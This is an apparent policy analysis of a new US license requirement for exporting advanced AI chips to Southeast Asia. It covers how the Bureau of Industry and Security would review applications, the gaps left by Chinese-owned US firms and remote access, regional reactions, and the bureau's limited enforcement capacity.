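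The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally shares license applications with the Defense, State and Energy departments. For goods it controls on national security grounds, it considers their type and quantity, possible military uses, destination and end user, and whether comparable goods are available elsewhere. The new chip requirement is in the section on "regional stability", but officials would probably ask much the same questions. A Malaysian buyer of 27 servers would have to explain where it would install them and what it would use them for.

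Officials could also visit the site before deciding. If they found an empty office, they could refuse the application while the servers were still in Los Angeles. The decision would be harder if they found a real data center with enough power, staff and customers, because its operator might still plan to resell the servers.

The license requirement would help more with repeated orders. The $176 million that Malaysian companies allegedly paid Earthmade would buy about 600 servers at the average price in the January order. Even if a reseller split the purchases among several manufacturers, all the export applications would go to BIS, which could notice that a few buyers in Malaysia were acquiring several hundred servers.

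An applicant could still deceive BIS by naming a real data center whose manager had agreed to vouch for the order, or by hiding that a Chinese company owned the Malaysian buyer. Someone could avoid applying by describing the servers as ordinary computers. A buyer could also tell the truth about its plans, receive the servers under a license and divert them a year later.

The new rule would make some of these lies easier to prosecute. A license application, unlike a manufacturer's end-user form, goes to the US government, and knowingly lying in one is a crime under ECRA. Prosecutors could charge an exporter with inventing an end user even if they could not trace the servers to China.

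If Lui knew that the 27 servers were going to China, though, the shipment was already illegal in 2024. The November rule gives officials an earlier chance to stop such a shipment.

### The Chinese-owned companies in California

The exclusion for American companies came into question within a week. On 25 November, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported that at least two of Nvidia's customers in the state have Chinese owners. Reporters examined dozens of corporate filings, court records and Nvidia's business relationships since 2023, according to *CBS Investigation* (Faisal, 2026).

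One of the companies is RiCloud AI, a San Jose data-center company owned by Yuxing InfoTech. RiCloud is one of Nvidia's "preferred partners", which gives it priority access to chips and technical support. CBS found that RiCloud's chief executive had graduated from a Chinese military university. That is a reason to ask questions, but it isn't evidence that the company diverted anything. Nvidia counted its sales to RiCloud as domestic.

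The other company, Aivres, makes servers. The Chinese server maker Inspur renamed its American subsidiary Aivres after the United States blacklisted Inspur in 2023, according to the OECD incident database entry *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026). CBS reported that some of the chips such companies bought had been sold or leased to businesses in Southeast Asia. AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026) notes that the US government has not accused RiCloud or Aivres of wrongdoing.

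A sale from Nvidia to RiCloud in San Jose is not an export, so the new rule does not require a license for it. If RiCloud kept the chips in California and rented remote access to them to customers in China, the remote-computing control would apparently not apply either. That control covers exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, and these chips would not have left the United States.

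The answer changes if a company like RiCloud ships the chips to its own data center in Malaysia. According to its summary, the rule exempts companies that either are headquartered in the United States or have a parent headquartered there. A company with its main office in San Jose seems to meet the first condition even if its owner is Chinese. But the exemption covers only the new requirement for the five countries. The 2023 requirement for companies with a Chinese parent still applies, so the shipment would need BIS's approval.

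BIS would probably refuse a license, because its January 2026 policy kept a presumption of denial for buyers outside China whose parent company is headquartered there (Federal Register, 2026). The 2023 requirement had caused confusion. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that the requirement applied wherever the subsidiary was, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Tech Times reported that Chinese companies might have been able to buy Blackwell chips without licenses for 18 months before that. Trump administration officials disputed that there had been any gap.

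A sale by Aivres to an independent Malaysian company also needs a license now, because the exclusion depends on who receives the servers, not who sells them. This could affect a large trade. According to Asia Times, The New York Times found that Aivres had exported at least $5.6 billion in technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, and that Chinese customers ultimately used the servers. That is almost 19 times the value of the servers Lui allegedly smuggled.

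The November rule may therefore do more to restrict trade that companies could conduct openly than to stop smuggling with false papers. Aivres's customers would need a license to receive new chips, and any that planned to supply more than the threshold to Chinese companies would also be subject to the remote-computing control.

Another measure that might have covered companies like Aivres is on hold. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule that would extend the restrictions on certain blacklisted companies to their affiliates, but suspended it that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. Even if the rule took effect, it would not make a sale within California an export.

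### Reactions in Singapore, Malaysia and the chip industry

Singapore responded the morning after BIS released the rule. Two ministries said they were contacting affected companies and talking to US officials about "trusted access" for Singaporean businesses, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). They also said Singapore did not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' export controls.

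The request for trusted access makes sense given the exclusion. An American cloud company in Singapore can receive new servers once its supplier files a report, while a Singaporean competitor has to wait for a license. Executive branch rules give the agencies up to 90 days to resolve or escalate most license applications. Even if BIS approves every honest application, the American company has an advantage with customers who need computing power quickly.

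The ministries promised to act against companies that broke Singapore's own laws, which can sometimes cover the same conduct as US export controls. Singapore did not rely on US export law in February 2025 when it charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would use their equipment.

Early coverage of the rule included no comparable statement from Malaysia, which had introduced its own permit requirement for US AI chips in July 2025. A company moving servers from Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong therefore needs permission from both the US and Malaysian governments. If the two governments shared Malaysian permit records, BIS could use them to help find shipments that nobody had declared to it.

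Lawyers for the industry have focused on the remote-computing threshold. Morrison Foerster advised companies to consider submitting comments on the level of the threshold and on how BIS combines linked data centers. Operators would have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, and might have to keep the computers serving Chinese companies separate.

In its comments on the AI Diffusion Rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) called export controls an important tool for national security. Its members mostly argue about how many customers the controls should cover.

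### Whether the rule will push buyers elsewhere

Huang has long argued that the United States should let the world build its AI systems on American hardware. If a Malaysian data center operator cannot be sure of receiving Nvidia chips, it might design its next building around Huawei's. Switching back would cost money once its engineers had written software for those chips, and its orders could help Huawei pay for better products. The license rule could then weaken the American companies it is supposed to protect.

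Tom's Hardware's *US govt committee slams Nvidia over shared campus with banned Huawei affiliate* pointed out that Huang's position also benefits Nvidia, which could supply both sides of the AI race. Nvidia would gain from looser rules whether or not they helped the country, though that does not make Huang wrong.

Buyers do not yet have many alternatives to Nvidia. Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's, and Chinese companies want most of it. AMD's advanced chips face the same US controls. For the next few years, a legitimate Malaysian buyer is more likely to wait for a license than to switch to Huawei.

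The objection is stronger if BIS is slow or unpredictable. A buyer may accept a two-month wait but not a year without an answer, particularly when a new generation of chips comes out every year. Some buyers might also rent from American cloud companies, which would suit the US government but not Southeast Asian governments that want their own AI industries.

### How much BIS can check

The license requirement gives BIS more information, but the agency has to read the applications, look into the buyers and visit some of the data centers. Bureaucracy Times identified enforcement capacity as one of the main uncertainties.

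Congress gave BIS about $235 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, up from $191 million the year before. The whole budget is smaller than the value of the servers in the Lui indictment, and it pays for controls on chips and many other goods, including machine tools and aircraft parts.

BIS has very few staff near the data centers. The Center for a New American Security reported in 2025 that the bureau had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. That region includes four of the five countries in the new rule, though BIS may have added officers since the report. Export control officers are based at US embassies and consulates. They check buyers before BIS grants a license and inspect goods after delivery. Staff from the United States and other embassy personnel can also help with these checks. In a typical year in the early 2020s, BIS made a little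 over 1,000 checks worldwide, covering all kinds of controlled goods.

A check also has to be thorough enough to expose dummy servers like those alleged in the Supermicro case, so the officer may need a technician. Location reports from Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool could help BIS choose which sites to visit, if owners keep the servers connected.

The threatened penalties against countries that tolerate evasion could make up for some of this shortage. Malaysia has far more customs officers at its ports than BIS could send, and they can legally open crates. Their seizure of 30 servers in an earlier case shows that they can find smuggled chips when they look. Whether they look more often will depend partly on what Washington offers in return, because Malaysia has less reason to spend money enforcing American rules if it expects its honest companies to wait months for licenses.
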